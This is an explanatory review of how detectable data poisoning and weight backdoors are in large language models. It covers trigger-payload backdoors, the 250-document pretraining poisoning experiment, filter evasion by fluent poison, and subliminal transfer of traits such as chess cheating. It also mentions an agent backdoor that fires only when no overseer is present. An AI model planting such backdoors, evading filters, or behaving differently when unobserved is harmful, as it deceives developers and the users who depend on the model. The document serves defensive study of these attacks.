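# How detectable are data poisoning and weight backdoors in large language models?

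## What a backdoor is and what it means to detect one

A backdoor in a large language model is a behaviour that someone has placed in the model and that appears only when a certain cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a date, a topic or a situation. The behaviour it switches on is called the payload. For example, the model may write insecure code, comply with requests it would normally refuse, or disparage a particular person. Attackers usually place a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to the training data to change the model's behaviour.

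Backdoors predate today's chatbots. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the first demonstrations involved image classifiers that did well on ordinary test pictures but misread a stop sign when it carried a simple visual mark. The paper concludes TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019 to develop ways of finding backdoors in finished models.

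A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it does this. In pretraining, a developer sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it scraped from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples to teach a task or a style of answering. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input. A backdoor is always present in the weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt, but the payload's activations appear only when the input contains the trigger.

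### One model, two ways of answering

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoor as a conditional policy, that is, a rule for answering with a condition built into it. Let x be the input, y the answer and T the trigger. Then:

- p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T
- p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) if it does not

Here p_b is the model's normal distribution of answers, and p_t is the distribution the attacker wants. When the trigger is a topic or situation, "contains T" must mean that the text fits that topic or situation, since it may not include any fixed string.

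*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. A small open model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model answers Lima. But in some of the training examples (12.5% in Khilar's experiments), a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target answer agrees with the user's suggestion. After training, the model answers Quito when "Quartz ledger:" comes before the same question, but its ordinary answers don't reveal the phrase. In the formula, p_b puts most of its probability on Lima and p_t puts most of it on Quito.

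The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. An attacker wants an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. The attacker also wants the model to perform normal tasks as well as before, because an owner would notice a decline. Khilar's working backdoors had attack success rates near 1.00, while accuracy on untriggered questions stayed at about 0.88.

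Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, set a stricter standard for a stealthy backdoor. A defender should find it hard to notice any change in the model's behaviour or to elicit the payload in an audit, and only the intended trigger should activate it. Many backdoors built for research fail the last condition. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often activate the payload too, which makes the backdoor easier to find.

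### The ways in

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker must control. For backdoors, the main distinction is between controlling some of the training data and controlling the model itself.

Poisoning pretraining data requires the least access, because the attacker only needs to control some of the documents that the developer will collect. Developers scrape more text than anyone can read through. NIST points out that some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever buys a lapsed domain on such a list controls what the next download collects from that address. The attacker does not control the rest of the text, the training procedure or the later fine-tuning, and the payload has to survive all of them. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment showing that it can, in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data left a measurable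 effect after fine-tuning for three of four payloads.

That 0.1% is a poison share, the fraction of all training data that is poisoned. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples. The difference matters because 500 poisoned examples make up 1% of a fine-tuning set of 50,000 but 0.001% of a corpus of 50 million documents.

To poison fine-tuning data, an attacker must control some examples in a collection that is much smaller and usually better curated than pretraining data. Developers often gather these examples, and people's ratings of rival answers, from large numbers of contributors, any of whom could be the attacker. A user can also poison a model unknowingly by training it on a dataset that someone else poisoned. The amount of poisoned data needed depends on the training method. Reese and colleagues report that placing one backdoor through human ratings took around 5% mislabelled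 data for models with up to 13 billion weights, and they cite 0.5% for an attack on a different method of learning from preferences.

An attacker who trains and publishes a model controls the data, the training procedure and the finished weights, and can check that the backdoor works before uploading the model. Because training is expensive and sharing is common, one popular upload can reach many users. Researchers at Anthropic had this control when they built the Sleeper Agents models, whose payloads survived safety training. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector, can also use this control to train the backdoor to escape it.

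An attacker can edit a model's weights directly without any training data, but needs write access to the model's files. An insider may already have that access. An outsider could get it by breaking into a hosting service. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security firm Wiz gained unauthorised access to private models on Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models. The Wiz researchers were looking for vulnerabilities and planted nothing, but vulnerabilities of that kind would let an intruder alter models. A rarer variant changes the model's architecture, the layout of its computations, instead of its weights, so a defender who compares only weights could miss it.

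An attacker can also put a backdoor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, such as a LoRA, that changes a base model when a user adds it. The attacker must control the adapter file and get somebody to load it. The base model can be genuine, so checking it alone doesn't show whether the combined model has a backdoor. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) cites work on malicious adapters alongside work on edited weights and poisoned fine-tuning data.

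If a backdoor's trigger is an unusual phrase, someone must get that phrase into the model's input after the backdoor is planted. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks on classifiers in the literature that need control over both training and test data. The attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger if it is a topic or a date. In one type of backdoor that Hughes and colleagues built, the trigger is any prompt about a certain famous person, so an innocent user can set it off. The trigger can also be a situation. Reese and colleagues describe a proof of concept with an agent (a language model that acts through tool calls such as shell commands or web requests) whose payload ran only when signs of a human overseer were missing.

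### Four questions that go by the name of detection

Checking for data poisoning means examining a training set, ideally before anyone trains on it. In the Peru example, a reviewer could detect the poisoning without looking at a model by noticing that "Quartz ledger:" keeps appearing before wrong answers. Attackers can make poisoning much harder to spot; in image classification, researchers have poisoned datasets without any single example looking suspicious. Finding poisoned data also does not prove that a model trained on it has a backdoor, because poisoning sometimes fails to create one.

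The question "Is this model backdoored?" is about a finished set of weights and has a yes-or-no answer. The TrojAI programme asked its research teams this question in rounds that mixed clean and compromised models. It chose this over searching for poisoned data because organisations that get models from outside vendors or public repositories can often see little or none of the training data.

Finding the trigger, called trigger recovery, requires more than detecting a backdoor. A detector can correctly flag a model as backdoored without revealing that the phrase is "Quartz ledger:". Trigger recovery is especially useful in practice because a defender can easily test a candidate phrase by typing it in front of a few questions and seeing whether the model's answers change. As Khilar notes, recovering a trigger therefore implies detecting the backdoor.

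The question "Is the backdoor firing now?" is about a single input. To answer it, a monitor might use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to flag a triggered prompt even if nobody knew the trigger beforehand. But it can only do this once the trigger appears in an input. If the monitor flags nothing for a month, the model may be clean, or it may have a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

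Removing a backdoor is a separate task. Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved, because a defender can weaken a backdoor without ever being certain that it is gone.

### What the defender can see

Whether a defender can answer any of these questions depends on what they have access to. NIST uses "black-box" and "white-box" to describe what an attacker knows, but below these terms describe what the defender can see.

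| Access | What the defender holds | What this makes possible | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Asking questions and judging the answers | A customer of a hosted model |
| White-box | The weights, and the activations on any input | Examining the inside of the model, and computing which inputs push it towards a feared answer | Someone who downloads an open model |
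| White-box with a reference model | The same, plus a trusted model for comparison, usually the base the suspect was trained from | Computing the weight difference | Someone checking a fine-tuned version of a known model |
| All of this and the training data | The examples that shaped the weights | Searching for the poison itself | The developer |

The weight difference, ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference, is the suspect model's weights minus the reference model's. It shows exactly what fine-tuning changed, so it excludes everything the base model already contained. Most of the remaining changes still relate to the ordinary task, and the trace of a trigger is mixed in with them.

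Defenders differ in prior knowledge as well as in access to files. A defender may know which payload to look for, have a few triggered examples, or have neither. Bullwinkel and colleagues criticize earlier detectors because they often require labelled examples of the backdoor, knowledge of the attacker's task, or training a new model. Their own method assumes access only to the model files. Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests, but has no training data or reference model. Khilar's defender has a reference model and a handful of clean fine-tuned versions of it, and never runs the suspect model.

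These choices determine how hard the search is, and a detection rate means little unless they are stated. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the defender has a trusted reference model. They are surely right about models of unknown origin, but the objection is weaker for a fine-tuned version of a public model, because the defender can download the base model, though someone still has to establish that the base can be trusted.

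### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

The obvious approach is to use the model a great deal and watch for anything odd. Suppose that a share p of test inputs contains the trigger. One random test misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of hitting the trigger at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million and the tester runs 100,000 tests, the chance is about 9.5%. It rises to 63% with a million tests and 95% with about three million.

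That calculation is optimistic, because a triggered input may not always produce the payload, and reviewers may not notice it when it does, especially if it is subtly insecure code. If the payload appears on half of the triggered inputs and reviewers recognise it half the time, the effective p falls to one in four million, and 100,000 tests have about a 2.5% chance of finding the backdoor.

One in a million is also a high estimate for an odd phrase. The tokenizer of Khilar's main model splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. That allows about 5.8 × 10^18 four-token sequences, and the defender does not know that the trigger is four tokens long. The odds improve if fragments of the trigger also work, or if the trigger is an everyday topic and the test prompts resemble real use. But if the trigger is a date that no test prompt mentions, p is zero and increasing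 N does not help.

A backdoor, by definition, changes a model's behaviour only on rare inputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalises this as a game in which the attacker changes a function on one particular input and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. Average behaviour on a test set is therefore nearly useless for telling whether a model has a backdoor. A defender has to look for traces that the backdoor leaves even when it doesn't fire. For some constructions, mathematicians have proved, under certain assumptions, that no efficient search of the weights will find the backdoor.

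### Why a good scanner can still be mostly wrong

Now suppose that someone builds a scanner that looks for such traces, and runs it over a public hub. The numbers here are invented. The hub holds 1,000,000 models, of which 100 are backdoored. The scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. (That 1% is the scanner's false positive rate, counted over models. The false trigger rate, counted over the inputs of a single backdoored model, is a different thing.)

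The scanner flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 1% of the 999,900 clean ones, which is 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 flagged models is therefore backdoored, and the scanner misses ten backdoored models. On a laboratory set of 500 backdoored and 500 clean models, the same scanner flags 450 backdoored models and 5 clean ones, so 99% of the flagged models are backdoored. This share is higher only because backdoors are more common in the laboratory set.

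For half of the flagged models on the hub to be backdoored, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.009%, or 9 clean models in 100,000. Published tests have not come close to establishing a rate that low. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms, but they tested only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would still have an 88% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.009% would require testing about 33,000 clean models without a false alarm.

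Nobody knows how many models on public hubs are backdoored. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild, and that testing models from public repositories with TrojAI's detectors revealed no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is some evidence that backdoors are rare, but it is weakened by the fact that the detectors also miss some backdoors. If backdoors are rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones.

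TrojAI's researchers found that models can develop trigger-like weaknesses without any tampering, by learning false shortcuts such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker may be able to exploit these "natural" trojans just like planted ones. When a scanner flags such a model, the alarm is hard to score as correct or false, because the flaw is real but nobody planted it.

A second scanner with the same error rates would shorten the list to 81 bad models and about 100 good ones if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. That independence is doubtful, because both scanners may well rely on the same traces. Trigger recovery offers a better check, since a defender can try each candidate phrase on the model it came from. Even then, a phrase that makes the model misbehave may be a general jailbreak, which gets around a model's refusals without a backdoor, and telling a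 jailbreak from a backdoor trigger takes further work.

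## The 250-document experiment on poisoned pretraining data

To poison pretraining data, an attacker has to get documents onto the web and into a developer's collection, so the danger depends largely on how many documents it takes. Until 2025, experimenters usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That assumption made larger models look safer, because developers train them on more text. Poisoning 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus would take 260 million tokens, which few attackers could supply.

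Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning a model takes a fixed number of samples rather than a fixed share of the training data, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

### How the experiment worked

The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, to separate the effect of clean data from that of model size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Eight combinations of model size and training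 set size, three poison counts and three random seeds made 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to have a harmless effect, making the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The team chose this payload partly because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be measured until the model has been trained to refuse them.

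They measured success by perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens t₁ … tₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The team took 300 openings of ordinary documents, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as success, because the text had visibly broken down by that point. The rise is an average over prompts, so it doesn't translate directly into an attack success rate.

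The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents affected both about equally. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training, after each model had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

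### Count against share

Because gibberish is an odd payload, the team also tested a switch from English to German after the trigger. They continued pretraining a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included examples of this switch. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

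The same was true of fine-tuning. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the backdoor needed. The team got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) later found that the number of poisoned examples also determines whether a backdoor takes hold when the payload is an agent's tool call, though its backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

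A likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

The team found one exception. A model updates its weights after each batch of examples, and when poison made up a large part of a batch, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. The team suspects that learning it takes a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples. This does little to protect developers, because poison scattered over the web would be spread thinly across batches anyway.

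Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of its clean counterpart on every benchmark the team used to compare them.

### One document in 619,000

For someone inspecting the data, the finding is bad news. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on about 260 billion. Its poison share was therefore

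420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

Poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model. If clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones, the largest corpus held about 155 million documents, with about 619,000 clean ones for each poisoned one.

An inspector who picked documents at random would have to read about 429,000 of them to have a 50% chance of finding a poisoned one. At one document a minute and 40 hours a week, this would take nearly three and a half years.

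Suppose an automatic filter reads every document, catches 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly discards 1% of the clean ones. It would remove 225 poisoned documents and about 1.5 million clean ones. Such a high ratio of false positives to true ones makes a model scanner hard to use on a public hub, but it matters much less here because developers already discard most of what they crawl. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran a sample of raw web pages through three public cleaning pipelines, which kept between 0.2% and 15.3% of them.

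The poisoned documents a filter misses matter more. The attack worked with 250 documents and failed with 100, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have left too few. But an attacker can use more than 250. To leave only 100, the filter would have to remove 96% of 2,500 documents, or 99.6% of 25,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filters need to catch nearly everything. That seems right for an attacker who can easily add documents, but less so for one who has trouble getting even a few hundred into the corpus.

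### What screening removes

Developers clean web text mainly to remove junk. In a typical pipeline, software extracts the main text from each page, identifies the language, applies rules about things like length, symbols and repetition, and removes near-duplicates. Some developers add a quality classifier, a small model trained to score how good a page is. Removing near-duplicates would stop an attacker who posted one document 250 times, but it does little against 250 different documents that share only a trigger.

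Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much text planted in public comments would get through such a pipeline. They didn't post anything on live websites. Instead they took archived pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers start from, and replaced real comments with poison. About 3.4% of pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them then passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product:

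0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 documents into the pretraining data, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this, although they acknowledge that their method couldn't detect some sites' protections against bots. Most of the pages that didn't make it into the data were lost for reasons that had little to do with the poison, since pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned ones.

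Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running three published sets of poisoned examples (film reviews, computer code, and the training data for a jailbreak backdoor) through public pipelines alongside clean versions of the same examples. Survival rates for poisoned and clean examples differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned examples survived more often. When the researchers added a perplexity filter, a rare trigger word in the film reviews lowered survival by 3.4 points, but the public pipelines don't include such a filter.

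A perplexity filter may well have caught the 250 documents, but Souly and colleagues put them straight into the training set. Their payload is an easy case for such a filter, because a long run of random tokens is about as surprising as text can be. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues ran a standard quality classifier over another kind of unnatural-looking poison, which they had not tried to disguise, and the classifier rated all of it low quality.

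Fluent poison can evade filters that discard high-perplexity text. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) compared biased answers planted in fine-tuning data with ordinary ones. The planted answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the ordinary ones, so such a filter would discard clean examples first.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web text to improve its quality, and Graf and colleagues tested how often poison survives this. Gibberish poison survived in 1.2% of documents. In examples meant to plant a jailbreak, the trigger survived in 6.7%, though the harmful answers usually remained. Plain claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rephrasing is therefore a promising defence against triggers that are odd strings, but a weak one against poison that reads like normal prose.

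Anomaly detectors, which look for examples unlike the rest, have done poorly even when poison made up a much larger share of the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test on a set of mathematics problems with 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. The poisoned share was about 2%, some 12,000 times that in the largest pretraining run. Most of the detectors, including a language model asked to judge each example's quality, found none of the poisoned examples. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

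Examining examples together may work better than judging each one alone, because poisoned examples have to push the model in the same direction and so must share something. *TraceGuard* (2026) applies this idea to datasets of captioned images and suppressed a range of attacks in 19 test configurations. However, it also removes some data from clean datasets, and adaptive attackers remain a problem. It is unclear whether the approach would work on web text, because many innocent phrases recur in a few hundred documents and some poison shows no visible sign of the behaviour it teaches.

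### Controlling the sources

A developer who can't recognise poisoned text can still be careful about where text comes from. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) proposed this as the main remedy in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They showed that an attacker could change the contents of some large datasets by buying lapsed web domains, or by editing a source such as Wikipedia shortly before someone copied it. Zhang and colleagues recount that spending about $60 on domains would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets.

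Both routes have fairly simple countermeasures. Publishers of a list of web addresses can include a digital fingerprint of each file, so that anyone downloading it later can tell whether it has changed. People who copy Wikipedia can randomise the order of copying, or wait long enough for moderators to undo bad edits. Carlini and colleagues supplied the fingerprint check for the most popular dataset downloader. At the time, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

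Since then, the necessary share has fallen. The 0.01% that $60 would have bought is about 60 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest run. Fingerprints also don't stop poisoning through comments, because a fingerprint only confirms that the page is the one the crawler saw. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what strangers have added.

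Deliberately bad text has also reached Common Crawl. Opponents of AI scraping now run tools such as Poison Fountain, which serves crawlers plausible text and code with errors in it, and Nepenthes, which traps them in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. They also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a widely used pretraining dataset, and found one Nepenthes page. They checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found errors in two thirds of it, yet a public code-cleaning pipeline kept 93.6% of the tool's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

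This shows that text from people who want to interfere with training can get into the data, although none of it was a backdoor and the researchers didn't train a model on it. Zhang and colleagues recommend using public announcements to block such sites, since activists had disclosed all three on Reddit, but someone planting a backdoor would presumably not announce it.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

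Souly and colleagues' main experiment stopped at the end of pretraining, but developers post-train models before releasing them. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Developers may then train the model on people's preferences between answers, and after that use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks.

When the team trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean pretraining data for at least 1,700 more steps, the switch to German gradually became less reliable, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one of these experiments, the backdoor also became more precise: phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the payload at first, but soon stopped doing so with clean training. Poison that arrives early in pretraining may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but harder to trigger by accident.

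The team also reports that its pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training in a small test with supervised fine-tuning. Earlier work had given mixed results. Souly and colleagues describe an experiment with 0.1% poisoned data in which the gibberish payload survived post-training but the jailbreak mostly did not. Anthropic limits the 250-document finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

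Graf and colleagues tried to instil a subtler effect that needs no trigger, a preference for one company over its rival. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At a 0.1% poison share, the largest model favoured the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%, which suggests that fine-tuning removes this kind of poison more thoroughly in larger models.

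Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with a more dangerous payload. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type shell commands. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program the attacker chose. The trigger was a rare string in one version and, in the other, any file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up in an innocent user's request.

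When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a file path, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts and the smallest on 13.1%. With the rare string as the trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 2.1%. These rates are higher than ordinary attack success rates because the researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tasks.

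Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose worked much better than imitations of a chat between a user and an assistant, and are also harder to filter out. The backdoor was barely visible after pretraining and emerged only once fine-tuning had taught the model the format in which agents receive requests. A developer who tested the base model and found nothing would therefore have only weak evidence that it had no backdoor.

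The differences in poison probably explain some of why these results differ. A preference between two companies affects ordinary answers, so ordinary fine-tuning may change it, whereas a rule about a rare situation may never come up in clean post-training. Hu and colleagues suggest that their prose documents teach the model a belief, which later training leaves alone because nothing contradicts it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some indirect support, although it is not a study of poisoning. It found that the effects of pretraining data on how well-behaved a model was persisted through post-training and later harmless fine-tuning.

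None of these experiments shows a few hundred documents producing a backdoor that survives full post-training. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% poisoning rate amounts to about half a million documents. When they cut the count to 2,500 in the largest model, using the rare string, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. That was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced the command less often, on 0.8% of prompts, so neither number is very reliable.

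These results also don't show whether the harder payload depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of clean text for every model size, so reducing the poison lowered both the number and the share. Their models and Graf and colleagues' were also smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model from 2025, which was itself far smaller than frontier models. If 250 documents were still enough for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an inspector would be looking for one document in about 24 million, but nobody has published a test at that scale. Many developers now finish pretraining on higher-quality text, and Hu and colleagues don't know whether that would change how well the poison survives.

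## Training data that carries a behaviour without showing it

In the pretraining experiments, each poisoned document contained the trigger, the payload or a statement of the rule connecting them, so a good enough filter could in principle have found it. In *Subliminal Learning*, by contrast, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on number sequences written by another model that preferred owls. The fine-tuned model picked up this preference, although the sequences contained only numbers, with no mention of owls for a filter to find.

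The finding matters because developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This practice is called distillation.

### How a preference travels through numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of every conversation, that told it to love a certain animal. Then they asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers and discarded answers that contained anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tuned the student, a copy of the same model without that instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each.

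Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. That result came from the best adapter size, and the effect was much weaker with very small or very large adapters. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, didn't transfer at all.

Training on any numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so these experiments need a control. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a particularly clean one in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to count letters in a text, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained with the same instructions and settings but on the original model's answers, scored 26.6%, so the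 improvement must have come from something in the teacher's answers.

The same team showed that more worrying behaviour can transfer too. They made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the board position, and trained students on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the control students.

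### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference did not transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with letter counting, where a student model from a different company scored 9.5% and its control scored 9.3%. Training that student model directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

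Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher started with the same weights as the student, and further training then changed them by a small amount Δ. Everything the teacher learned is in Δ, including its preference for owls. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

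Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so to this approximation the step never takes the student away from the teacher, and it takes the student closer whenever their outputs differ. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the argument doesn't depend on what the input is about. The student can't easily copy the teacher's habits with numbers without also picking up the preference for owls, because the same change in weights produced both. The argument doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because Δ would have a different effect on that student or none.

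The theorem covers one small step, and doesn't establish how far the student will move or whether the preference will show up in its answers. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the wolf-loving teacher only had an instruction in its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how a preference set by a prompt can transfer. The paper found that such an instruction acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it was writing numbers, almost none of the preference transferred.

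A teacher model passes on its preferences much more reliably when the student shares its starting model, though this is not strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested families of small models whose developers had varied the starting weights and the order of the training data. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

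Tang and colleagues also disagree with Nief and colleagues about whether the effect depends on adapters. Nief and colleagues saw it vanish when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights, but Tang and colleagues produced it that way in a model with 160 million weights. Developers therefore can't assume that avoiding adapters protects them.

### What a filter could look for

A filter that checks examples one at a time cannot detect the behaviour if every example is an ordinary list of numbers. Any trace must be in how the whole dataset differs from what an unbiased teacher would have produced.

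Tang and colleagues looked for such a trace by measuring how often a biased teacher used each number, then building new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Students trained on these sequences still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of models, and 5% to 36% in another. A defender could detect such a shift in frequencies, but only by comparing the data with output from a clean version of the same teacher.

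Other researchers traced the signal to the few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Hiding these tokens from the student mostly stopped the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). But a defender who doesn't know which preference to look for can't find them. Rewriting the data looked more practical because it doesn't require this knowledge. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal.

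That defence is less reliable with ordinary prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to everyday instructions and answers, and tested 11 defences that work on the data. None reliably stopped the student from picking up a favourable attitude to a chosen person, country or religion. In their main comparison, no filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and the filters flagged clean examples about as often. One filter was a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. Paraphrasing every answer with another model often weakened the effect but did not reliably remove it.

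The simpler versions of the filters did catch every poisoned example in an older attack that used a conspicuous trigger word. The attitude also passed between models from different companies, so using a different base model for the student didn't prevent the transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the wide range of subjects in the data. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models from different companies learn similar associations between subtle wording and the target.

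The attack requires a lot of control over the data. In most of these experiments, every example was poisoned. The strength of the effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, whereas in the 250-document experiment the number of poisoned documents mattered. So the attack is mainly a danger when a developer relies on one outside dataset or one untrustworthy teacher, and mixing in examples from other sources should weaken it. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human readers would notice anything.

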